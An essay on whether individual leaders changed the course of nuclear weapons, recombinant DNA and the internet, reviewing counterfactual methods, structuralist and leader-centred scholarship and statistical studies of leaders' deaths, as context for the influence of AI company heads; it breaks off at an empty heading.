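# How much individual leaders changed the course of nuclear technology, recombinant DNA and the early internet, and what this says about the heads of AI companies

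## What it means to say that one person changed a technology's course

Many people associate the atomic bomb with J. Robert Oppenheimer and the World Wide Web with Tim Berners-Lee. Such an association does not show that the person changed what happened, because someone can be central to an event that would have gone much the same way without him. Historians disagree about how often that was the case. The disagreement now matters in practice because a handful of executives run the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and much public argument assumes that these executives' personal choices will shape what AI becomes. Nuclear technology, recombinant DNA and the early internet are older cases whose outcomes historians know. Each was a dual-use technology, with both peaceful and harmful or military uses, and a fairly small number of people had decisions to make about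 each.

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium's, in a very fast chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence for fission in Berlin in December 1938, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. Nuclear power stations use a slower, controlled chain reaction, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it further for weapons. The decision-makers included physicists such as Leo Szilard, who worried early about what to publish; General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme; Oppenheimer, who directed its laboratory at Los Alamos; and Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman.

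Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then put foreign genes into bacteria, which copied them as they multiplied. Bacteria altered this way could eventually make human insulin. Some biologists feared that they could also carry cancer genes or drug resistance out of the laboratory. A weapons programme could use the same techniques to make a germ more dangerous. Berg and his colleagues had to decide whether to continue their experiments and whether to warn anyone. Officials at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had to decide what conditions to attach to grants.

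The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Department of Defense paid for and that first linked computers in 1969. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, a set of rules that Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf designed to let separate networks exchange data. Tim Berners-Lee, at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, designed the web, which runs on top of TCP/IP. The internet carries hospital records, military orders and stolen passwords, and the encryption that protects a shopper's card number can also hide a spy's messages. Officials in Washington decided when to let commercial traffic in and how far to regulate it.

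### Circumstances or people

A structuralist account explains events by conditions, such as rivalry, money and the state of science, that would have pushed almost anyone in the same position the same way. An agency-centred account explains them by the beliefs and choices of particular people. Students of war and diplomacy have argued about these two approaches for longer than historians of technology have, and much of the useful method comes from their work.

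In *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack (2001) argued, against Kenneth Waltz, that individuals shape international politics. Waltz had traced its main patterns to the relative power and position of states. Byman and Pollack open with Prussia, which was close to defeat by France, Austria and Russia in January 1762, when Czarina Elizabeth of Russia died. Her successor, Peter, idolised the Prussian king, made peace at once and ordered his armies home, and Prussia survived.

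A structuralist can accept that such people existed and acted, but usually argues that wider conditions produced them. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) describes an argument of this kind about Mikhail Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War. In this argument, economic and material constraints pushed Soviet leaders almost inevitably towards a change of policy, and Gorbachev's new ideas were themselves an effect of those constraints.

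Both camps are making a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened if some earlier fact had been different. Structuralists have often disliked counterfactuals (the historian E. H. Carr thought them a parlour game), but they need them as much as anyone. For example, James Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, considered the thesis that Soviet foreign policy followed mainly from Russia's international position. To support this thesis from the Soviet case alone, a scholar has to argue that any regime in Russia, communist or not, would have made essentially the same choices.

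### Three tests

The political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967), in *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, separated two things that arguments about great men run together. One is whether history could have dispensed with the action. The other is whether it could have dispensed with the actor, or more exactly, as Greenstein put it in a footnote, with the actor's personal characteristics. Each gives a test:

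- Action test: would the outcome have differed if this decision had gone the other way?
- Replacement test: would the person most likely to have held the post instead have decided differently?

An act can change the outcome even if any plausible person in the same position would have done the same. If a treaty will lapse without the foreign minister's signature, the signature matters a great deal, but it doesn't matter who the minister is if every plausible minister would sign. It is also possible for a committee member to cast a vote that nobody else in the seat would have cast and not affect the result, because the motion is decided eleven to one.

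Richard Ned Lebow's *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) describes how a historian might run the replacement test on Gorbachev. The other possible successors to Konstantin Chernenko in 1985 were Viktor Grishin, Grigory Romanov and Yegor Ligachev. From their careers, stated preferences and political debts, a historian can infer what each would probably have done in the Soviet Union of that year. Lebow and George Breslauer carried out a similar exercise on Soviet and American leaders and concluded that other strategies could have sped up, slowed, altered or derailed the process that ended the Cold War.

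The third test is persistence, meaning whether the effect lasted or others soon undid it or caught up. Peter of Russia passes this test, rather surprisingly. Although his wife Catherine soon overthrew him, the armies allied against Prussia never recovered their advantage. The test is often harder to pass in technology, because a rival who is a year behind may need only a year to catch up.

### What a person might change, and by how much

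Changing the course of a technology can mean at least five things: changing whether it arrives, when it arrives, what form it takes, how people use it, or what rules govern its use. A person can affect one of these without affecting the others. A scientist who has no influence on whether a discovery happens may still bring it forward by six months, which would be trivial in peacetime but could be decisive in a war. An engineer may settle a design that millions of people then build on, even though another design would have worked. So a claim that someone did or did not matter is incomplete unless it specifies which outcome is meant.

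For any one outcome, the size of the claim is a difference between two probabilities:

*personal effect = P(outcome with this person) − P(outcome with the likely replacement)*

Suppose the director of an agency must decide whether to back a licensing law for a dangerous material. The law has a 0.8 chance of passing with her in the post and a 0.6 chance with her deputy, who would probably replace her. Her personal effect is the difference, 0.2, which is much less than the credit she will get if the law passes. If the next government has an even chance of repealing the law, whoever ran the agency, then the chance of a lasting law is 0.4 with her and 0.3 with the deputy, and her effect on that outcome is 0.1.

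The 0.2 can be taken apart. Say the director would back the law with probability 0.75 and the deputy with probability 0.25, and say the law passes with probability 0.9 if the agency backs it and 0.5 if not. The action test gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The replacement test gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Multiply them and the answer is 0.2 again; multiply by the even chance of survival and it is 0.1. A zero at any step makes the whole effect zero, which is why a dramatic decision proves so little by itself. (The multiplication works only if the director affects the law through this one decision. If she is also a better lobbyist than her deputy, the formula still holds but the shortcut fails.)

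"The likely replacement" can be hard to specify. There may be several candidates, in which case the sensible estimate averages over them, weighted by their chances of getting the job. The date of the swap matters too. A successor who takes over on the morning of a decision inherits the staff, habits and reputation that the founder built, much of which might be missing if the founder had been replaced ten years earlier. More generally, Greenstein noted that skilled actors reshape their surroundings, so an analyst who takes the surroundings as given will underestimate those actors' influence.

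### When a counterfactual deserves belief

None of these probabilities comes from direct observation. Fearon described the difficulty in statistical terms. A study's degrees of freedom equal the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes, minus one. A single case with a single proposed cause has minus one degrees of freedom, so no inference is possible. The analyst has to add cases, either real ones that resemble the original or an imagined one without the cause. Only one country built the first atomic bomb, so real comparisons are scarce.

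Imagined cases are easy to invent, however, and people tend to choose the ones that suit them. Jack Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) sets out rules to limit this, building on an earlier list by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. Under these rules, the change to the past should be small and easy to imagine, a "minimal rewrite". Changes of leader often qualify, because a close election or a sudden death can put a different person in office while leaving the economy, the institutions and the foreign rivals unchanged. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 does not qualify, because whatever produced it would have changed so much else.

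Supposing that the same leader chose differently may require a large change to history. If the leader missed an option because a message went astray, Levy would accept the change as minimal. If the leader rejected the option because it cost too much or would have brought punishment at home, the historian must also change those pressures, and the change is no longer small. Likewise, supposing that the head of a company had waited is a large change if waiting would have driven away her investors.

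The links between the change and its result must also be explicit and consistent with one another. Levy's example of a failure is the economic historian Robert Fogel's estimate of how the American economy would have grown without railroads. Fogel supposed that canals and other technologies, including the motor car, would have filled the gap. Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars could have built railroads. Levy allows that law, finance or politics might have blocked railroads and not cars, but then the historian has to say so and defend the claim.

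A counterfactual should also fit what is known about the beliefs of the people involved, the resources they had, and any generalisations that hold about such situations. In a 2017 forum with Colin Elman and Benjamin Mueller, *Forum on “Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis”*, Niall Ferguson wanted to drop the requirement to fit generalisations, arguing that history has no well-established ones. Levy concedes that there are few and settles for generalisations that hold under particular conditions.

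A counterfactual becomes less reliable with each step it adds to the chain of events. If there are five steps, each with a 0.8 chance given the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about one in three. Levy cites a later rule of Fearon's that would limit counterfactuals to well-understood mechanisms over a short range, and adds that the analyst must allow for other people's reactions, which may push history back to its old path. This is in tension with the persistence test, because whether an effect lasted thirty years is often what we most want to know about a technology and what a counterfactual supports least.

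Elman and colleagues report that the historian Francis Gavin also warned that the method draws scholars towards accidents and individuals and away from underlying conditions, because accidents and individuals are easier to change in a thought experiment. Being able to picture a different leader easily is not evidence that the actual leader mattered. Lebow and Tetlock found that experts' judgments of what might have happened also shift with the wording of the question.

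### President Gore and the Iraq War

The best-known recent use of the replacement test concerns the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. George W. Bush won the 2000 election by a few hundred votes in Florida, so very little history has to change to make Al Gore president. Frank Harvey's *Explaining the Iraq War* argues that Gore would probably have gone to war too, although many scholars had assumed he would not. Harvey also objects to the method of these scholars, who compared Bush going to war with Gore keeping the peace and hardly considered that Gore might have gone to war.

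His evidence covers Gore, Gore's likely advisers, Congress, public opinion, the intelligence services, the allies and Saddam Hussein. Adeed Dawisha, in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy* (2013), a symposium on the book, found the case compelling and repeated some of the quotations. In April 2000 Gore said, "We have made it our policy to see Saddam Hussein gone." Intelligence on Iraqi weapons was poor on both sides of the Atlantic, partly because Saddam wanted Iran and Israel to think he was armed. In the same symposium, Bruce Gilley summarised the mechanism as momentum. Once a president had threatened force through the United Nations, as Gore had long favoured, he could not easily back down when the threat failed.

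John Ehrenberg, also in the symposium, objected that replacing Bush with Gore changes too much. Harvey wanted to know whether the neoconservatives, the advisers who had long pressed for Saddam's removal, were necessary for the war. The clean comparison would be a Bush administration without them, because a Gore presidency also removes Bush and much else. Ehrenberg also denied that the neoconservatives were marginal, noting that eight of the 24 people who signed the 1997 founding statement of the Project for the New American Century, a neoconservative pressure group, went on to influential posts under Bush.

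A speech Gore gave in San Francisco in September 2002 is also direct evidence against Harvey. Gore, then out of office, warned that Bush's course on Iraq could damage the fight against terrorism. Harvey's defenders can answer that opposing a war is easy for someone out of office, and that Gore might have felt otherwise as a president reading the daily intelligence. The disagreement is partly about what the war was for, which remains unsettled. Joseph Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the scholarship into a school that stresses fear of weapons and terrorism and another that stresses the wish to preserve and extend American dominance. Fear after the attacks of September 2001 would have affected Gore too. An ambition to remake the Middle East is easier to tie to the people Bush appointed, though not only to them.

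Ehrenberg also argued that even if Gore would have invaded Iraq, the neoconservatives could still have played an important part in the invasion that took place. More generally, when either of two causes would have been enough to produce a result, removing the one that produced it would have changed nothing. The replacement test therefore measures how much difference a person made, but it does not settle who brought about the result or who deserves blame for it.

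A finding about one outcome also does not carry over to another. Elizabeth Saunders, who wrote *Leaders at War*, pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva that Harvey had neglected what kind of war Gore would have considered fighting. She argues that presidents' beliefs about threats influence how the United States intervenes, including whether it tries to transform the other country's institutions, and that the kind of war a president has in mind affects the decision to start one. Bush could have had almost no personal effect on whether there was a war and still have had a large effect on what the Americans attempted in Iraq afterwards.

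## The arguments for circumstances and for individuals

Kenneth Waltz wanted to explain patterns that recur under all sorts of leaders, such as arms races and alliances against the strongest power. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959) he sorted explanations of war into three "images": the behaviour of individuals, the internal organisation of states, and the position of states in a world with no government above them. He preferred the third. His theory does not predict whether a President Gore would have invaded Iraq, and he did not consider this a fault.

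Waltz argues that because no authority protects states from each other, each state must look after its own security, whatever else it wants. Even a benign state has to prepare, because it cannot be certain of its neighbours' intentions. States that prepare badly lose territory or independence, and the others copy the methods of the most successful. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz compared this to a market. The owner of a firm may care about profit, fame or the welfare of her staff, but if she ignores her costs for long enough, she goes bankrupt. The surviving firms therefore look as though they all aimed for profit, even if some of their owners had other aims.

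A structuralist therefore doesn't have to believe that leaders are alike. Byman and Pollack dispute Waltz's earlier claim that human nature is constant and so cannot explain why war comes in some years and not in others. They reply that people vary enormously and that a few are exceptional, like Napoleon. That is true, but it barely weakens the market argument, which allows for any variety of leaders as long as the ones who misjudge get punished. Their objection about intentions is stronger. Some states that are already secure go to war for more territory or prestige, and Stephen Walt's work showed that the distribution of power alone predicts alliances poorly.

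### Why societies adopt technologies they might have refused

The economist Robert Heilbroner made the classic case that technology shapes history in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technology advances in a roughly fixed order, because each stage needs knowledge and skills that earlier stages supply. Nobody could have built a nuclear power station before there was an electrical industry. But he limited the claim to a period when markets drove technical change and governments had few means of steering it.

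Langdon Winner, a political theorist, described a different kind of pressure in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), in which people build a large system to serve some purpose and then adjust their purposes to suit the system. For example, an electricity company with a costly new plant has a strong reason to persuade its customers to use more electricity. Winner also thought that societies drift as their inventions have unintended consequences, so they may end up with an outcome that nobody chose.

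Many historians and sociologists of technology later rejected this way of thinking, which they called technological determinism. When they studied how particular machines were developed, they found rival designs, dead ends and disputes. The historian Alex Roland compares technology to an open door. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports his view that people choose twice, once when they invent something and again when they decide to use it.

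The political scientist Allan Dafoe accepts the door. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he added that military and economic competition "forces us through". He had set out the mechanism ten years earlier in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), and it has four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and most groups are free to ignore it.
2. One group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength.
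3. That group expands at the expense of others, or threatens to.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or lose resources to those who have.

How long a group can keep refusing depends on the size of the adopters' advantage. Suppose adopters and refusers start with equal resources, and the adopters' resources grow 2% a year faster. After 35 years the adopters have twice as much as the refusers. If the difference is 20% a year, this takes less than four years. These figures are invented, and real advantages change over time. But when the advantage is small, a society can refuse for a generation, even though the mechanism is operating the whole time.

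Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. In his telling, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them to stop making guns, and the country lost the technology for about two hundred years. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years later a new government took power in the emperor's name and set out to learn all it could from Western industry. Historians have disputed that Japan lost firearms, since its gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in modest numbers. But the country had certainly fallen far behind in artillery and had no steam navy, and that is enough for his argument.

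The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner. He also doubted that modern Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, designs its cities for fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot, although he thinks an appeal to national security can still move governments to reform. So the mechanism needs rivals who can do harm, a technology that gives a real advantage, and enough time for the harm to occur. It also applies to large populations over long periods. Dafoe observes that scholars who study daily decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find determinism. He compares the first group to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and so dismiss a colleague who has noticed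 that the tides follow the Moon.

There is some systematic evidence for the competitive pressure. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that countries adopt new, mostly foreign technologies faster when power is spread among more states. They interpret this as a response to the fear of attack or coercion. The finding supports Waltz's and Dafoe's claims about the average country, but it doesn't show that any particular country had to adopt any particular technology. Milner and Solstad also argue that the pressure works through leaders, who become more willing to pass helpful policies as competition rises.

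### What competition leaves undecided

Dafoe's mechanism predicts adoption, but its predictions about timing are much less precise. In the interview he argued that some breakthroughs in AI could not have mattered before computing became cheap, and that once it was very cheap some student would probably have stumbled on them. Between those two points, an individual might still have changed when a breakthrough happened.

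The form a technology takes is even less fixed. Dafoe cites an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. Britain long had many small, local power systems, which Hughes thought suited its taste for local democracy. It moved towards a national grid only when the old arrangement became too expensive, around the Second World War. Two different forms of the same technology therefore survived for decades in competing countries. But Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate such cases, and that the winning design usually won because it was better.

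Rules are the least settled. A country or company that gives up an advantage alone loses ground to its competitors, but a rule that binds all the serious competitors, and that they can enforce, puts none of them behind. Competition is therefore a reason to expect unilateral refusals to fail, but apart from the temptation to cheat, it is no strong reason to expect agreements to fail.

Dafoe also has to explain why people behave competitively when wars are rare. He argues that they anticipate conflict. A government can imagine losing a war and reform before it happens, much as an aircraft designer tests wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. This is plausible, but it means that individuals still matter, because somebody has to judge how strong the rival is and how soon the danger will come. A leader who overestimates the danger will race unnecessarily. Dotson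 (2015) examines the social processes that lead people to believe a technology is unavoidable, a belief that can itself lead to the technology's adoption.

### When leaders have room to choose

Byman and Pollack expect leaders to matter more under three conditions: when one person holds most of the power, when the pressures on a government conflict or are ambiguous, and when circumstances are changing fast.

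Their example of conflicting pressures is Margaret Thatcher's decision to fight Argentina for the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Foreign Office advised her against sending a task force, defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, and the Treasury worried about the cost. The United States wanted a diplomatic solution. In most polls before the fighting, the public thought the islands were not worth British lives. Thatcher sent the task force anyway. A prime minister who followed her departments' advice might well have negotiated, so this war is better evidence of personal influence than most.

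Byman and Pollack also compare Saddam Hussein of Iraq with Hafez al-Asad of Syria, two brutal dictators who lost Soviet protection at the end of the Cold War. Saddam seized Kuwait, while Asad joined the American-led coalition against him, curbed Syria's involvement in terrorism and even considered peace with Israel. Comparing two real leaders avoids some of the trouble with imagined ones, but their circumstances weren't identical. Byman and Pollack themselves say that Saddam attacked Kuwait to escape economic hardship, and it is hard to know how Asad would have behaved with Iraq's debts and army.

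The larger weakness, which they admit in their footnotes, is how they chose their cases. They looked mostly at wars and at leaders famous for starting them. If many reckless leaders stayed at peace and so never became famous for recklessness, the link between personality and war would be weaker than it appears. Their thirteen hypotheses still have to be tested on cases other than the ones that suggested them.

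Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen developed the idea about changing circumstances further in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last, so six months of bargaining that fix a rule for thirty years would count, and five years that fix a constitution for two centuries might too. They suggested judging a juncture by how much it raised the chance of the eventual outcome and by how long the effect lasted relative to the juncture itself.

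They also insisted that a juncture can end with no change. Otherwise a historian could reason in a circle, calling the period before a big change a juncture and then citing the juncture to explain the change. To avoid this, she needs evidence that the constraints had loosened, such as serious support for several options, which she could have recognised before she knew the result. A period may also be critical for one institution and ordinary for another.

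Such a period can give even an unremarkable leader lasting influence, as it did Helmut Kohl. *Do leaders matter?* (Edele, 2022), a review of Ian Kershaw's book *Personality and Power*, reports Kershaw's judgement that Kohl would have been a footnote if he had resigned as West German chancellor in 1988. He had little to do with the fall of the Berlin Wall a year later, but he took the initiative afterwards, and a united Germany has outlasted him. Josip Broz Tito had far more personal force. Kershaw credits him with the Yugoslav partisans' victory over the German occupiers and with keeping Yugoslavia together and out of the Soviet bloc, but the country broke up after his death. A dull leader can therefore pass the persistence test when one who had an enormous effect in his lifetime fails it.

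Even Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. This was part of his reason for joining DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he could advise its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. He was speaking as their employee, so his praise of their character is weak evidence. But his reasoning shows that someone can believe in the mechanism and still think it worthwhile to influence particular people.

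### Unusual leaders and weak selection

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda argues that some leaders hardly matter and others change the course of events. He told the Harvard Gazette (2012) that he started from a puzzle. The social scientists who said leaders hardly matter had powerful arguments, yet nobody could read a life of Napoleon and believe that he changed nothing.

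Most organisations choose their heads by filtering candidates over a long period. A party, an army or a large company watches its candidates for decades and drops the ones who seem odd, reckless or merely unfamiliar. The remaining candidates closely resemble each other, so it makes little difference which of them gets the job. Mukunda calls such leaders "modal". When the filter is weak, or when a crisis or a famous name lets someone get round it, an "extreme" leader, who is very different from the alternatives, can take power. An extreme leader has a large effect only if the constraints inside and outside the organisation are loose enough to let her act on her differences.

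Suppose candidates' willingness to take risks ranges from 0 to 10. If a strict selection process rejects everyone outside the range from 4 to 6, the winner and the runner-up can differ by at most 2 points. Without a filter, they can differ by as much as 10. Strict filtering therefore largely determines the result of the replacement test before anyone takes office.

Weakly filtered leaders should therefore do unusually well or unusually badly. Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders?* (2012) reports that Mukunda classes Thomas Jefferson and Neville Chamberlain as filtered, and Abraham Lincoln, Woodrow Wilson and Winston Churchill as unfiltered. Churchill had sat in Parliament for most of the forty years before he became prime minister, so "unfiltered" has to mean something like "the ordinary process would have rejected him" rather than just inexperienced. That is harder to establish,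 and it is tempting to decide it with hindsight.

*Beyond Politics*, a chapter of the same book, extends the theory to other fields. Mukunda argues that Albert Dunlap destroyed the appliance maker Sunbeam, that Jamie Dimon saved the bank JPMorgan Chase, and that both men had bypassed the usual filter. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly confirm it, because any sample of striking chief executives will contain large effects. The theory does help identify which leaders to study, such as founders, who avoid the filter of promotion but still have to satisfy investors.

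A structuralist can reasonably reply that filters often fail because of a crisis, and that crises have structural causes. Britain, for example, turned to Churchill because Germany was winning. Mukunda can accept this, since a crisis may explain why a country took a chance on someone unusual without explaining which unusual person it got.

### How anyone could know

Political scientists have become interested in leaders again, and Kaarbo (2018), in *Personality and International Politics*, describes a turn towards decision-makers in international relations theory. Jervis (2013), in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, was rather sceptical about the new work, and the question of how we would know is harder than whether leaders matter.

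The effects of leaders and circumstances are hard to separate because the two often change together. A country that elects a hawk has often become more hawkish already, and might have followed a harder policy under her opponent too. Leaders also change their minds once in office. If a president's speeches match her decisions, she may be expressing a conviction she has always had, or the situation may have shaped both. And no two leaders face quite the same problem, because the second inherits the results of the first's decisions.

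Researchers have answered by measuring leaders before they take power. Elizabeth Saunders's *Leaders at War* traces what future presidents believed about foreign threats years before they had to deal with any. Others use facts that holding office cannot change, such as education, occupation and military service. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2020) survey this "personal biography approach" in *Studying Leaders and Elites*.

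Measuring leaders' beliefs early deals with the problem that leaders adapt to the job. It does much less about selection, since voters who choose a former general may already want what a former general would do. In a roundtable on Saunders's work published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Reiter questioned how far early beliefs explain why presidents expected different results from intervention. Schwartz, the only historian in the group, argued that the situation at home and abroad can matter more than a president's beliefs, even in deciding whether an intervention happens at all. The cleanest way to deal with selection is to find cases where chance decided whether a leader was removed, such as assassination attempts where the bullet hit or missed, and compare what followed. This requires many leaders and some statistics.

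### Experts and the Cuban missile crisis

A historian with only one case has to rely on judgement, and psychologists have tested that judgement on the Cuban missile crisis, the best-studied crisis of the nuclear age. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and prepared for an invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

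Some evidence from the Cuban missile crisis suggests that individual leaders mattered. In *The Missiles of 1962*, Katzenstein (2025) points out that ten days of discussion never brought Kennedy's advisers to an agreement on which he could act, and that he made part of the deal without most of them knowing. The United States also had about seventeen times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. On a crude structural view, this should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and encouraged Kennedy to attack them, but Khrushchev sent them and Kennedy did not attack. However, Katzenstein thinks that dread of an accidental war pushed both leaders to the same conclusion. He also stresses the choices of people far below them, including the base commanders and submarine captains who stopped malfunctions from escalating. By one crew member's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine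 wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo on 27 October, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists in world politics how far they believed in various covering laws, which are generalisations used to explain single events, such as the claim that nuclear weapons make great powers cautious. They also asked how plausible the specialists found various close calls, in which a small change sends history down another path. Experts who trusted nuclear deterrence tended to dismiss scenarios in which a Cold War crisis became a nuclear war, and believers in the balance of power tended to dismiss scenarios that undermined that theory. The tendency was stronger in people who liked firm explanations and disliked ambiguity.

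An expert can defend her theory in several ways against the claim that a small change would have altered history. She can deny that the change was possible, deny that it would have had much effect, or accept that the effect would have been large but argue that other forces would soon have brought history back to its old course. Any of these may be a good argument in a given case. But if experts' theories predict which alternatives they accept, an expert's verdict that "it could not have gone otherwise" is partly a restatement of her theory and gives it little independent support.

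The second part of the work was an experiment on the missile crisis. For successive days of the crisis, experts estimated how likely some peaceful ending had become and how likely the more violent endings still were. Every possible ending was one or the other, so the two probabilities for each day should have added up to one.

Some experts judged the violent endings as a single group. Others first divided them into fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it, then by whether there were fewer than 100 casualties or more, and finally into conventional and nuclear wars. The experts who divided the violent endings thought them more likely, and went on thinking them possible until later in the crisis. Their probabilities for peace and for violence added up to more than one. A companion experiment on the rise of the West to world power produced the same pattern. The experts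 most open to alternative outcomes were also the most prone to this error.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had found the same effect with much simpler material in 1994. They asked students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The total was higher because a list brings to mind things that a general description leaves out.

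The total above one shows that the experts' two answers about Cuba are inconsistent, but not which is nearer the truth. Experts who know that the crisis ended peacefully may underestimate the danger until someone makes them think about it in detail.

Even so, a detailed archival history does what the second group of experts did. It goes through the meetings one by one and describes each option that somebody nearly took, so the reader comes away feeling that the outcome depended on a few people. A brief history that lists the structural pressures makes the same outcome feel certain. This may partly explain Dafoe's observation that close-up studies find choice and broad ones find determinism. A reader can ask what chance the historian would give to every outcome, including the one that occurred, and check that the probabilities add up to one. The reader can also ask whether the historian gave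 the structural pressures as many pages as the near misses.

### Where the predictions differ

The two sides agree on a fair amount once they state their conditions. Waltz leaves particular decisions unexplained, and Byman and Pollack accept that strong institutions reduce a leader's influence. Both sides could accept that a useful weapon spreads among rivals. They disagree about what to expect when the leader changes but the circumstances don't, and about how long an unusual choice lasts.

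| What to look at | If circumstances decide | If particular people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals of a country that has gained from a new technology | They adopt it under any leader, sooner where competition is fiercer | Similarly placed countries adopt it at different times or refuse it, depending on who leads them |
| A major discovery | Several people reach it at about the same time | Without one person, it would have come much later |
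| A leader's accidental death | Policy continues much as before | Policy shifts, most of all where one person held most of the power |
| Leaders who got round the usual selection | Their results resemble those of other leaders | Their results are more extreme, both good and bad |
| Records of closed meetings | People with different beliefs come round to the same choice | One person overrules the others, and the likely successor would not have |
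| An unusual design, rule or act of restraint | Rivals or successors soon undo it or catch up | It lasts after the person has gone |

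## Statistical studies of how much leaders matter

Comparing countries' economic growth is an unreliable way to measure how much their leaders mattered. Income per head grew by about 6% a year in Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and shrank by about 3% a year in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, under Mobutu Sese Seko. But Singapore might have grown fast under almost anyone, as several other Asian economies did. Growth also affects who stays in office. American voters re-elect incumbents more readily in a boom, and coups are rarer where the economy is growing quickly. A leader who is lucky early on therefore tends to stay in power longer, so long-serving leaders get some credit for what was really luck.

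### Deaths in office

In *Do Leaders Matter? National Leadership and Growth Since World War II*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied unexpected deaths in office, because these change the leader at a moment unrelated to the economy. They listed 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 105 who had died in office, not counting those killed during coups. Of these, 65 died of natural causes, 12 died in accidents (mostly air crashes) and 28 were assassinated. They excluded the assassinations because a failing economy can provoke one. They also excluded 15 deaths that lacked growth data for the period before or after, and five that came too soon after another leader's death in the same country, which left 57 deaths.

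For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The average change was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if some deaths removed good leaders and others removed bad ones. So they looked at the size of the changes in either direction. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than the ordinary ups and downs of growth in those countries would produce if leaders made no difference.

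They calculated from this excess that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. After five years, the economy is 7 or 8% larger than it would have been under an average leader. They assumed that a leader's quality is unrelated to that of the previous leader. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, a variance this high would occur about 6% of the time, and a second test based on rankings put the probability at about 2%. Both probabilities fell when the sample excluded leaders who had served less than two years. When Jones and Olken reran the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deaths caused it.

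The results differed more sharply between autocracies and democracies. Among 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality corresponded to about 2.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. Among 22 democratic leaders, the changes in growth were no larger than chance would produce. The effect was especially strong among autocrats who ruled without political parties, though there were only nine of them, and undetectable among the 15 autocrats who ruled with parties. Byman and Pollack had predicted much the same from their case studies.

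Each of these deaths is a replacement test with a real successor, so nobody has to guess who would have taken over or what they would have done. But the method can detect an effect only when the successor governs differently, and if Mukunda is right about selection, a party replacing a dead prime minister will seldom pick someone who does. The result for democracies therefore doesn't show that prime ministers' decisions are unimportant, and 22 deaths may also be too few to reveal a modest effect.

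Jones and Olken also looked at what changed when leaders died. Inflation shifted after the deaths of autocrats, which suggests that monetary policy depended on the person in charge. They found no convincing change in government spending, trade or armed conflict, though wars are rare enough that they could easily have missed an effect on conflict.

### Assassinations that failed

Assassins have reasons for choosing their targets, but once they have fired the gun or planted the bomb, whether the leader dies depends a lot on luck. In November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

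In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed, and the moves lasted. Whether an attempt succeeded also affected how intense small conflicts became.

The gap could have arisen because an autocrat's death clears the way for reform, or because surviving an attempt gives him an excuse to arrest his opponents. Either way, luck affected who could govern and under what rules, and the effect outlasted the crisis. This is better evidence of lasting effects than the growth study provides, since that study followed most countries for only five years after a death.

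### Which leaders made the difference

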